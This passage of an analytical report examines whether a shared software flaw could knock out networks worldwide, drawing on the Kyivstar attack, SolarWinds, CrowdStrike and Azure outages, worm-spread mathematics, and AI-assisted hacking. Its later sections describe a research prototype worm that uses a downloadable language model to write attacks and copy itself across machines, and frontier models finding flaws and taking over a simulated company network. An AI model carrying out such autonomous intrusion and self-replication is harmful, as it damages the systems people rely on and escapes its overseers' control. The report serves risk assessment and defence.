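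### The attack on Kyivstar

Each of these accidents began with people or programs that already had access to the system. An attacker first has to get that access, but can then choose the worst moment, destroy what engineers need for repairs, and attack again.

The clearest example is the attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, on 12 December 2023. About 24 million customers lost service. Some air-raid sirens, cash machines and card terminals stopped working. Customers bought SIM cards from Kyivstar's two main competitors, whose networks became crowded but kept working.

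Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that the attackers had been inside the network since at least May and probably had full access by November. They wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers and, he said, destroyed the operator's core. He blamed Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. The operator's chief executive said the attackers got in through an employee's account.

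Calls began to return on the second day, and Kyivstar had restored all its services by 20 December, eight days after the attack. Rogers had also lost its core network, but its engineers could restart routers that still had their software. Kyivstar had to rebuild systems while, according to Vitiuk, the attackers kept trying to damage them.

The Kyivstar attack shows that an attacker can deliberately disable a national operator for days. It is weaker evidence that one software flaw is enough, because the attackers used an employee's account and then spent months inside the network. They also disabled only one of Ukraine's three main operators. Russia had strong reasons to disable all three at once, but had not managed to do so in almost two years of war. To repeat the attack worldwide, an attacker would need similar access to hundreds of operators, or to something they share.

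### A corrupted update from SolarWinds

Attackers can gain that wider access through a supplier. In 2020 attackers secretly added code to updates for Orion, network-monitoring software from the American company SolarWinds. The updates came from SolarWinds' servers and carried its genuine digital signature. Up to 18,000 customers installed them between March and June, and the intrusion did not become public until December.

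In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to exploit nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of the 18,000 customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its spies wanted information from selected organisations, and each further break-in took work and increased the risk of discovery.

The 0.6% figure reflects what the attackers wanted, not how many customers they could have harmed. Attackers trying to disable computers would have had less reason to be selective. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya worm began with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and wiped the computers it reached.

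Someone could deliberately cause a failure like the Ericsson accident by hiding a change in core-network software. A member of the Japanese communications ministry's accident panel raised this possibility in January 2019, according to the ministry's *Telecommunications Accident Review Meeting* minutes. The member described software altered to fail on a particular date, such as Christmas, and doubted that anyone could check for it.

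An attacker would still have to get the change past the supplier's checks and into the versions that many operators use. Operators could return to older software, as SoftBank did, but that would work only if the older version did not contain the change and engineers could still install it. If the change had been there for years, operators might have to return to a much older version and lose security fixes.

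### What staged release catches

In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, waits to see whether they keep working, and then sends it to larger groups. This should work well against a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, the accident would have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

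CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not do this for the small files about new attack methods. It has since begun releasing those files in stages too and given customers more control over when they receive them.

Security companies send out updates quickly because a file that describes a new attack is of little use if it arrives after the attack. Every few minutes, Cloudflare replaces the file that helps it recognise automated traffic, because attackers change their methods quickly. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database roughly doubled the size of this file, pushing it past the 200-entry limit in Cloudflare's software. Because the company sent the file to its whole network, the software failed around the world. The part that crashed was written in Rust, which prevented a memory error but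 did not prevent the outage.

ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services, notes that Cloudflare had another outage less than three weeks later, on 5 December. While trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare made a change through a system that sent settings to its whole network within seconds. Just over a quarter of the web traffic it handled failed for about 25 minutes.

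Microsoft's experience suggests that some urgent updates can be released in stages. Its Azure Front Door service, which directs internet traffic to customers' applications, receives new security data every day. Microsoft releases this data in stages over more than 12 hours, according to Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (*Azure Front Door*, 2025). Changes to customers' own settings also went through stages but reached the whole world in five to ten minutes, because customers expected them to take effect quickly. Both of the service's outages in October 2025 began with such changes.

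On 9 October, the protective system blocked faulty data, but engineers then bypassed the system during a manual clean-up, and the data disrupted service mainly in Europe and Africa. On 29 October, faulty settings got through without anyone bypassing the system. They passed every health check because the servers did not crash until a delayed clean-up task ran, and by then the settings had reached the whole network.

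The outage affected at least 20 Azure services, according to The Stack. The customers affected included an airline, an airport and a telecoms company, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Microsoft has since made the servers process new settings immediately, so that faults appear during the checks. It also slowed worldwide changes, at first so that they took about 45 minutes, and planned to give each server an isolated program, called Food Taster, to try new settings before the rest of the server used them.

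Staging works only when a fault appears before the next group receives the update. Ericsson's certificate expired nine months after SoftBank began using the software, and no operator could wait that long at every stage. SoftBank now tests new software with its clocks set to future dates, which should reveal an expired certificate. This testing would not reliably reveal a deliberate fault, because the attacker could set it to trigger on a date or under a condition that the tests do not cover.

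Staged release is a strong defence against many accidents. It is weaker against an attacker who has taken over the company that sends the updates, because someone with access to the release system might also be able to skip the stages. It would still help if the attacker could corrupt an update but not change how the company distributed it.

### Signatures, rollback and separate regions

Code signing is meant to stop devices from installing an impostor's software. The software's maker adds a digital signature to each update, and the device checks that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. This makes it much harder to replace an update on its way to a phone. But the check can't detect the maker's own mistakes, or changes an attacker made before the software was signed, as happened at SolarWinds.

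Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is useful against both accidents and attacks. It worked well at SoftBank because the company kept several older versions. At CrowdStrike, it protected computers that had not yet received the file but did little for those that had already crashed. At Rogers, the engineers did not know which change to reverse.

Azure's automatic rollback system kept a copy of the last settings known to work. On 29 October the faulty settings passed the checks, so the system saved them as the new good copy. Even after a server had the right settings, it needed about four and a half hours to reload hundreds of thousands of them. Microsoft has since made it easier to return to any earlier copy and aims to recover in less than ten minutes. An attacker might try to delete or corrupt these copies, so the company also needs some that its everyday systems cannot change.

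Dividing a service into regions limits damage if the regions do not share the component that fails. AWS's regions partly met this condition. SoftBank's two centres did not, because they ran the same software. Azure Front Door had equipment at more than 200 locations and could survive the loss of an entire region, but every location received the same settings. Failures across regions still occur. On 30 September 2026, several Azure networking services began to fail intermittently in multiple regions, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*.

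A standby that runs different software offers more protection than a second site. After the Ericsson accident, SoftBank planned to add standby machines from another supplier. The ministry's panel thought this was reasonable for SoftBank but warned against treating it as a general solution. The approach costs more, the standby machines may lack some functions, and switching between suppliers could itself cause failures. A standby also has to be large enough to handle millions of phones reconnecting at once.

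### When engineers cannot get in

Companies often run their repair tools on the systems they may need to repair. This saves money, but when the system fails, the tools can fail along with it. Rogers' engineers lost their management network, and AWS had to restore some of its internal tools before it could make further progress. AWS customers also could not open support cases for almost three hours during the outage. The support service had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty subsystem there blocked legitimate users.

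Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the dashboard where they change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether visitors are human, and Turnstile had also failed. Customers who wanted to send traffic around Cloudflare might therefore have been unable to.

The remedy is a separate way for engineers to reach the network, with its own connection and login system, and staff who practise using it. Rogers now has backup connections from other companies and has given its emergency teams a second way to communicate. These arrangements work when one operator fails, but if a shared flaw stopped all the operators in a country, a competitor's SIM card would not help, and engineers would need satellite phones, private radio or somebody already at the site.

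A separate route for emergency access also gives attackers another target, as the attack on Viasat's modems showed. An operator therefore has to protect this route as carefully as its core network, while making sure its engineers can still get in if the core fails.

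## How fast a failure can spread

Engineers can protect only the machines that a failure has not yet reached, so the claim's fourth premise, that the failure outruns the response, depends on how fast the failure spreads. Worms, which use each infected machine to help infect others, are the best-measured example.

### The growth of a worm

Researchers usually describe a worm's growth with an equation from the study of epidemics. In this equation, i is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and β is the number of machines that each infected one can infect per hour at the start, when targets are plentiful. The infected share then grows at the rate

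di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Early in an outbreak, 1 − i is close to 1, so growth depends almost entirely on how many machines have the worm. Twice as many infected machines infect twice as many new ones, so the total keeps doubling. Later, more of the worm's attempts reach machines that already have it, so growth slows.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and estimated β at about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, a worm starting on one of 360,000 vulnerable servers would take almost six hours to infect a tenth of them. It would then reach nine-tenths in less than two and a half hours, leaving very little time for administrators who noticed the outbreak only once it was large.

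The equation assumes that nobody repairs anything. In practice, owners clean infected machines or disconnect them. If they do this at a rate of γ per hour, the equation becomes

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

An infected machine now stays infected for 1/γ hours on average, and in that time it infects β/γ others if targets are plentiful. The outbreak grows only if β/γ is greater than 1. To stop Code Red this way, administrators would have had to deal with each infected server within about 33 minutes on average. They would also have had to patch it, or the worm could have infected it again.

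A worm that starts on one machine reaches a million after about 20 doublings (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, while Code Red's doubled about every 37 minutes. Twenty doublings would take just under three minutes at Slammer's speed and about 12 hours at Code Red's. The researchers seem to have treated the doubling time as the time one machine needs to infect one other. But new victims start infecting others at once, so the growth equation gives a shorter doubling time. At Code Red's rate of 1.8 new infections per infected machine per hour, the total doubles every 23 minutes and reaches a million in under eight hours.

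Neither worm got near a million machines. Slammer ran out of vulnerable servers long before that, and it also slowed down after about three minutes because its copies were sending so much traffic that they filled the connections they needed to spread. At its early speed, it should have infected 90% of its targets in less than three minutes, even allowing for the shortage of targets towards the end, but it took about ten. Other worms fell short because their creators made mistakes, or because firewalls and patches protected many of the machines they tried to infect.

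The worms that reached the most computers were slower. ILOVEYOU spread in 2000 through an email attachment that people had to open. It infected 50 million computers in ten days, according to a figure Halstead and Righetti cite.

### Four outbreaks

| Worm | Reach | Time | What stopped it | Was there already a patch? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red, July 2001 | More than 359,000 servers | Less than a day | Its author had programmed it to stop | Yes, for a month |
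| Slammer, January 2003 | At least 75,000 servers | About 10 minutes for 90% of its targets | It ran out of targets | Yes, for six months |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 300,000 computers | About 230,000 in the first 7 hours | A researcher triggered its off switch | Yes, for two months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Perhaps 670,000 computers | Hours | It spread only within connected networks | Yes, for three months |

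The first version of Code Red infected few servers because a mistake made all its copies try the same addresses. A corrected version began to spread on 19 July and had found most of its targets by midnight UTC, when it stopped. It was meant to overwhelm the White House website with traffic, but the attack failed, Science News reported.

Some infected servers had the wrong time on their clocks, so the worm survived on them until 1 August, when it was programmed to resume spreading. By then β had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour. The worm had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that administrators had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between. That was a good response by the standards of the time, but an 11-day outage would have been a disaster for a phone network.

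The Slammer worm infected Microsoft database servers. It fitted into one short message, which each infected server sent to an average of about 4,000 random addresses a second without waiting for replies. With 75,000 vulnerable servers among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one attempt in 57,000 should have succeeded, so each server should have infected another about every 14 seconds. The measured rate was one every 8.5 seconds, which suggests that there were more vulnerable servers than the researchers could count.

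The Slammer worm had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic still caused outages. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes failures in part of Bank of America's cash-machine network and in the terminals that emergency staff used to enter 911 calls in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines also cancelled some flights. The harm was widespread but uneven, and most of the large companies that carry long-distance internet traffic stayed online throughout.

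WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded payment. It infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 150 countries, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), and it disrupted hospitals across England.

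Halstead and Righetti put the worm's doubling time at about 1.2 hours. At that rate, it would double only six times in the first seven hours, far too few to get from one computer to 230,000. It must have spread faster at first or started on thousands of machines.

Before encrypting anything, WannaCry checked whether a meaningless web address led to a live page, and stopped if it did. A security researcher registered the address for a small fee about seven hours into the attack, and most of the damage stopped. Nobody knows for certain why the worm's creators included this check. A more careful attacker would have left it out, so WannaCry's reach is weak evidence of how far such a worm could spread.

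Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate how fast WannaCry could have spread. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that it could infect. If nobody had patched them and the worm had kept doubling every 1.2 hours, it would have infected all of them in about another 13 hours. The shrinking number of uninfected computers, which the 1 − i term accounts for, would not have slowed it much. The worm would still have infected half of the computers in 13 hours and nine-tenths in 17.

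Halstead and Righetti consider such figures much too high, because owners would have disconnected and patched their machines as news of the attack spread. In scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, a severe worm infects roughly 30 to 73 million computers, or at most 4% of the world's total. But that worm needs an employee at each company to open an email first, which WannaCry did not. Halstead and Righetti also point out that security has improved. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and modern security software can detect when one machine suddenly contacts thousands of others.

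### NotPetya and Maersk

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims could not recover their files by paying. It arrived through the Ukrainian accounting program's update, then spread inside each organisation's network using EternalBlue and passwords it collected from infected computers. The passwords let it infect patched machines too. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the wider internet for victims.

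Estimates of how many computers the worm infected are poor. The figure of 670,000 is based on one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. The damage inside individual organisations is clearer. The worm infected about 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and about 70% of those at the post office, where staff tried to shut down their systems after discovering the attack.

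The shipping company Maersk had the accounting program on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. From there the worm spread through the company's worldwide network and came close to wiping all its data. Maersk kept many copies of the records its network used to recognise staff and computers, but the worm destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the server shortly before the worm arrived. The company's chairman said the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

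Companies that the worm didn't infect also lost money. One study that Halstead and Righetti cite estimated that the infected companies lost $1.8 billion directly, while companies that depended on them lost $7.3 billion in revenue.

NotPetya is strong evidence that a worm can disable a worldwide company within hours from one point of entry. It is weaker evidence that a worm could do the same to the world's phone operators, because their networks are less closely connected than Maersk's offices were. Operators exchange calls and roaming data, but an engineer at one cannot normally log in to another's computers. A worm could still spread between operators through a supplier with access to many of them, much as NotPetya reached Maersk.

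### Flash worms

Code Red spent most of its time in a slow early phase, when few machines were infected and nearly all their attempts to infect others failed. Staniford and colleagues argued in 2002 that an attacker could avoid this phase by listing vulnerable machines in advance. They called the result a flash worm and calculated that it could infect almost every vulnerable server on the internet in tens of seconds.

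Two years later, some of the same researchers decided that they had been too cautious. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated a worm of this kind using measured internet delays and the speeds of real infected machines. In the simulation, it infected 95% of a million servers in 510 milliseconds. At that speed, the time a message takes to cross the world becomes one of the main limits on how fast the worm can spread.

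No flash worm had appeared outside a simulation by then, and none of the later worms described here was one. The attacker's list is a weakness because machines move, disappear or receive patches while the attacker compiles it. If a machine meant to pass the worm to many others is not vulnerable, the worm may never reach those others. Building an accurate list of a million machines also means contacting them beforehand, which somebody might notice.

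The simulated worm needed a million servers that anybody on the internet could contact directly. Servers in 2002 were often this accessible because they had to accept connections from unknown computers, and they kept the same addresses for long periods. Phones are much harder to reach. Mobile operators commonly assign many phones the same public address and discard incoming traffic that no phone requested. A phone's address can also change whenever it reconnects, so a list of addresses would soon be out of date.

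Many operators now give phones addresses in a newer format, IPv6. A phone typically gets its own block of 2⁶⁴ addresses and uses only a few of them, so finding it by guessing is impractical. At its peak, the Slammer worm tried 55 million addresses a second across all its copies. At that rate, trying every address in one phone's block would take more than 10,000 years.

An attacker would do better with phone numbers or contact lists, which lead to real phones. This is why the simulated message virus in the 2009 study of phone viruses finished spreading within hours. But such messages pass through an operator or app company that can block them, while the direct connections that made Slammer so fast had no such checkpoint.

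If a flaw only crashes phones, the attacker has to send every message, so the number of crashed phones grows at a steady rate instead of doubling. If the attacker can send 1,000 messages a second and each phone takes two minutes to restart, no more than about 120,000 phones would be down at once. To keep 390 million phones down, the attacker would have to send more than three million messages a second and avoid every filter. A crash that lasts until somebody repairs the phone would be far more dangerous, because the number of phones down would keep rising.

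### A worm that needs no particular flaw

The four worms could use only attacks that their programmers had chosen in advance. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the University of Toronto prototype, which uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The model is free to download and runs on computers that the worm has taken over, so no AI company could switch it off.

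The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines to imitate a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. They gave every machine at least one known weakness, such as a published software flaw or a default password. They released the worm 15 times and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network.

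Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, which news reports rounded to "nearly three-quarters". But 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm had correctly identified.

Patching any one flaw would not have stopped this worm, because it could look for another way in. It also used flaws that became public after the model's training ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws from April and May 2026 and gave the worm access to published information about those flaws. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An attacker with such a worm would not need the single shared flaw that the claim is about, so the first premise would matter less.

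But the AI worm copied itself to only about three machines a day, while Slammer infected tens of thousands in ten minutes. Slammer sent the same short message to every target, whereas the AI worm had to examine each one and write an attack for it. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes the model made in the code. The model dates from 2025, and Guan and colleagues expect newer ones to make fewer such mistakes.

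A network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would spread on a larger one. The number of infected machines rose steadily at first, rather than doubling as the equation predicts, and then more slowly once only the difficult machines remained. If the overall growth had been exponential, the number would have doubled about every 38 hours, and the worm would have needed about a month to infect a million machines. Halstead and Righetti mention a laboratory test with 50 machines in which WannaCry did not spread exponentially either, although it almost certainly did on the internet.

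The test conditions favoured the worm in other ways. No machine ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and every one had a weakness. The researchers also ran the language model on shared processors, so the worm did not have to wait until it had captured enough computing power of its own. They warn that this may have made the measured times too short. However, a real attacker would teach the worm to hide, and the researchers deliberately did not.

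Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off alarms. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had questioned the deliberately vulnerable targets, added that the worm has to move large model files around a network, which security staff could notice. He expects this defenders' advantage to shrink as models get smaller.

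Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit organisation for AI security, took the result more seriously. He called it "bigger than Mythos" because an ordinary free model had been good enough (Goldman, 2026, *A new AI-powered computer worm*). David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who did not work on the study, called it a "wake-up call" but said that the same technology can help people find and fix weaknesses (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*).

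Lahav and O'Reilly have the better argument about an outage in the near future. A worm that takes days to cross an office network gives security staff time to notice it, and the experiment included neither phones nor an operator's core network. McGraw's point is about where the technology is heading. The low success rate is more a reason to agree with him than a reassurance, because it comes from a small model that is already old.

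### Worms, updates and people

A central update can spread faster than any worm on record. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, or more than 100,000 a minute on average. Slammer infected roughly 7,000 a minute in its first ten minutes, and WannaCry about 550 a minute in its first seven hours. CrowdStrike did not have to search for targets, because a company that sends out updates already has an accurate list of the machines to update. The author of a flash worm would have to compile such a list first.

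People usually need hours or days to respond. Slammer began early on a Saturday morning, UTC. Many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had already infected almost every server it could. The filters relieved the overloaded networks without saving any machines. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

WannaCry spread slowly enough for one researcher to limit its reach, and the AI worm would leave far more time to respond. When a failure spreads in minutes, people can shorten the outage but can do little to limit how many machines it reaches. The fourth premise is therefore well supported for exposed servers and central updates. It is much less certain for phones, because operators and app companies can block an attack sent through messages.

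An attacker can also gain time by hiding. If Slammer had stopped sending messages after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and they might never have found some of the infected machines. A worm could spread quietly and disable all its hosts at once later, so that it doesn't shut down machines it still needs for spreading. But Halstead and Righetti note that such a worm is harder to write, and the longer it waits, the more likely somebody is to find it.

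### What filters and separate networks can slow

If filters block 90% of a worm's attempts to infect machines, β in the equation falls to a tenth, and people have ten times as long to remove each infected machine. The table gives the longest average time they could take and still stop the outbreak, using β of 1.8 per hour for Code Red and 7 per minute for Slammer.

| Share of attempts blocked | Time to remove a machine with Code Red | Time to remove a machine with Slammer |
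| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 minutes | 9 seconds |
| 90% | 5.6 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| 99% | 2.3 days | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 23 days | 2.4 hours |

Fairly ordinary filters would have given administrators a realistic chance of keeping up with a worm like Code Red. For people to keep up with Slammer, filters would have had to block 999 of every 1,000 infection attempts. The filters also have to be in place before the outbreak, because blocking 99% of attempts does little good if it starts after most of the machines are infected.

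Slammer was unusually easy to filter because its messages all looked alike and used a channel that few people needed for anything else. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. Similarly, phone operators could block a harmful text message that always looked the same, but if the attacker kept changing it, they might have to choose between letting some through and stopping all texts, including bank codes and emergency alerts.

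Network separation means dividing a network into parts that exchange only the traffic they need. A worm can still spread within one part, but it has to find a way into the next. At Maersk, stronger barriers between countries might have confined the damage to Ukraine. The Ghana server survived because it was temporarily cut off from everything else, and companies can get the same protection by deliberately keeping a backup offline. Guan and colleagues also recommend separation against AI worms but did not test it.

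Barriers work less well against a worm with several ways to spread. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, used at least five, including email and infected web pages. Many firewalls let email through without checking it, so Nimda reached computers inside networks that had blocked its other routes. An AI worm could try more routes, and passwords it found on one machine might work on others. The separation between parts of a network also weakens over time as staff add connections for convenience, and the systems that manage the network usually need access to all of it.

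Automatic defences can react within seconds, but they need to distinguish an attack from normal heavy traffic. Staniford and colleagues found that a defence would have to compare reports from many places to recognise a flash worm, and that the worm would finish spreading before the comparison was complete. They proposed briefly delaying a fraction of traffic in case it was part of an attack. This would be tolerable for email but awkward for phone calls, where people notice even a short delay.

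The most reliable way to stop a worm is to disconnect the machines it could reach, as many sites did in 1988. A phone operator that does this protects its equipment but cuts off its customers, which may be all the attacker wanted. AT&T's automatic protection similarly cut off customers in 2024. An operator that has already divided its network can disconnect one region or one service and keep emergency calls working in the rest.

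## How AI changes the finding, exploiting and fixing of flaws

The worms Code Red, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya exploited flaws for which patches had been available for one to six months. The attackers did not need to find new flaws because so many machines were still unpatched. But writing a good exploit took skill that few people had. AI systems can now do much of that work, and they can also find flaws that nobody has patched. They help defenders find and repair the same flaws. But a patch protects a machine only after somebody has tested and installed it, and AI has done less to speed up those steps.

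### What the models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs many firewalls. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it. A flaw like that in a phone's kernel or an operator's core network would largely meet the claim's second and third premises, but OpenBSD runs on a tiny share of the world's machines. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that could give an outsider full control of certain servers, and it wrote a working exploit. Anthropic said that nobody helped the model after the first instruction.

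The largest jump was in writing exploits. Anthropic gave its models known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to take over a computer.

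The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had Mythos attack a simulated company network. Going from an initial foothold to full control took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. No security staff were monitoring the network, so the result applies best to small and poorly defended organisations.

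OpenAI's models have a similar record. The Hacker News (2026) listed their finds, including 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser and five in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome. They also found HTTP/2 Bomb, an attack that can disable web servers running major programs from several makers, including Microsoft and Cloudflare. This attack is closer to the claimed shutdown than most of the other finds, because it disables machines without taking control of them and affects programs written by different teams.

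Published test scores go out of date quickly. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) gave 28.9% as the best result on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in large programs. Two months later, Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and by November a researcher using OpenAI's Codex had found the Java4Shell flaw in about an hour.

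Anthropic gave selected companies and free-software projects access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. The partners named at the start included Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, and Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones. The list did not include the modem makers MediaTek and Qualcomm or the network-equipment makers Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, although about 40 other organisations also got access. The head start may therefore have gone mainly to the layers that were already best defended, even though a flaw in a modem or core network can cut off phones directly.

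### What the models did alone

Criminals have started to use the same abilities. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported the first zero-day exploit it had seen that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular free tool for managing computers over the web, but it still required a valid password. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained tutorial-style notes and an invented severity score. The attackers had planned to attack many targets, and Google thinks its warning to the tool's makers may have prevented this.

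| Result | What the model did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FreeBSD flaw, April 2026 | Found the flaw and wrote the exploit | Set the task and reported the flaw |
| Simulated company network, April 2026 | Completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts | Built the network and left it undefended |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | Probably helped to find the flaw and write the exploit | Chose the target and planned the attack |
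| PHP flaws, August 2026 | Helped to find and exploit the flaws | Directed the search, checked the results and told the software's makers |

By spring 2026, the models could therefore do the individual technical jobs alone, while people still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results. Defenders also need people to check what a model reports, because many AI-generated reports have turned out to be false alarms or minor errors (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). In OpenAI's programme for free software, *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the findings before the software's volunteer maintainers see them (OpenAI, 2026). Attackers can skip most of this checking, because they only have to run an exploit to find out whether it works.

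None of these results involved disabling a phone network. To do that, an attacker would have to combine several of the abilities in the table and use them on equipment that is harder to obtain than FreeBSD, which anyone can download and study.

### PHP2Shell

The fullest test so far of how AI affects the race between exploiting flaws and patching them began with PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. An outside security audit in 2024, PHP's first in several years, pointed to an error in how it handled a shortage of memory. Nobody knew how to use the error to take over a server, and each possible fix risked slowing PHP or breaking other programs. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, as Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026).

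On 11 August 2026 Calif reported that attackers could use this error and a related one to take control of a server without a password. According to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (2026), Calif's researchers had worked with OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. Wiz said that exploiting them took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps".

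The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, made the repair its top priority. It sent the fix to large web hosts and software distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until Thursday 22 October.

Somebody outside that circle already knew about the flaws by 17 October, when Amazon recorded an attempt to use them, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). On 20 October, an anonymous post about the flaws appeared on the discussion site Hacker News, along with a screenshot of Calif's exploit tool and a video of it working, which Calif had published by mistake. The post and the video were deleted, but copies kept circulating. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, recalls that the rumours were right about how serious the problem was but wrong about most of the details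 that would have helped site owners protect themselves.

The foundation brought the release forward to Wednesday 21 October. Early that day Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published versions containing the fix before everyone else could get it, which let attackers study the change and work out the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026) rejects those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. Amazon's record shows that at least one attacker was trying to exploit the flaw by then, but that is a weak reason for helping others find it.

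Governments from the United States to Japan told site owners to install the patch or consider going offline. Owners took down hundreds of sites that Wednesday. Some Wikipedia services and the forum 4chan went offline, according to Sabin. Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP and whether the patch had reached their machines.

Large-scale attempts to exploit the flaws began shortly after the release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful attacks on his decoy servers, whose setup made success easier. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement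 linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

The confirmed harm that followed was small in scale. Corvin (2026) reported on 28 October, in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, that attackers linked to China had broken into 24 firewalls. Three weeks later, PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by the incomplete October patch, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. The mass break-ins many had feared did not happen in October, and in early December Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

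### How close the race was

Defenders had 71 days between Calif's report and the public patch, and the flaws stayed secret for most of that time. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits this secrecy with preventing many break-ins, but thinks "we got lucky" because the flaws were so hard to exploit.

This outcome was at least partly luck. Trail of Bits says it has an exploit that gives full control of ordinary, busy servers, which it has not published. The attack was therefore technically possible within days of the patch, and one of the few teams known to have managed it was on the defenders' side. If a hostile group had finished first, the same flaws could have done much more harm that week.

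The case also shows that a patch does little for machines that no one maintains. The PHP project no longer fixes versions older than 8.2, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get the fix. An internet survey found 5.1 million addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. These counts include machines that an attacker could not exploit.

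The outages on 21 October happened because owners responded to the flaws by going offline for a few hours rather than risk a break-in. A phone operator would find that choice much harder, since its customers may need to call an ambulance. Phone calls also depend little on PHP, so even a successful mass attack would mainly have hit websites and the apps that rely on them, leaving phones and core networks working.

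### More flaws found, few of them fixed

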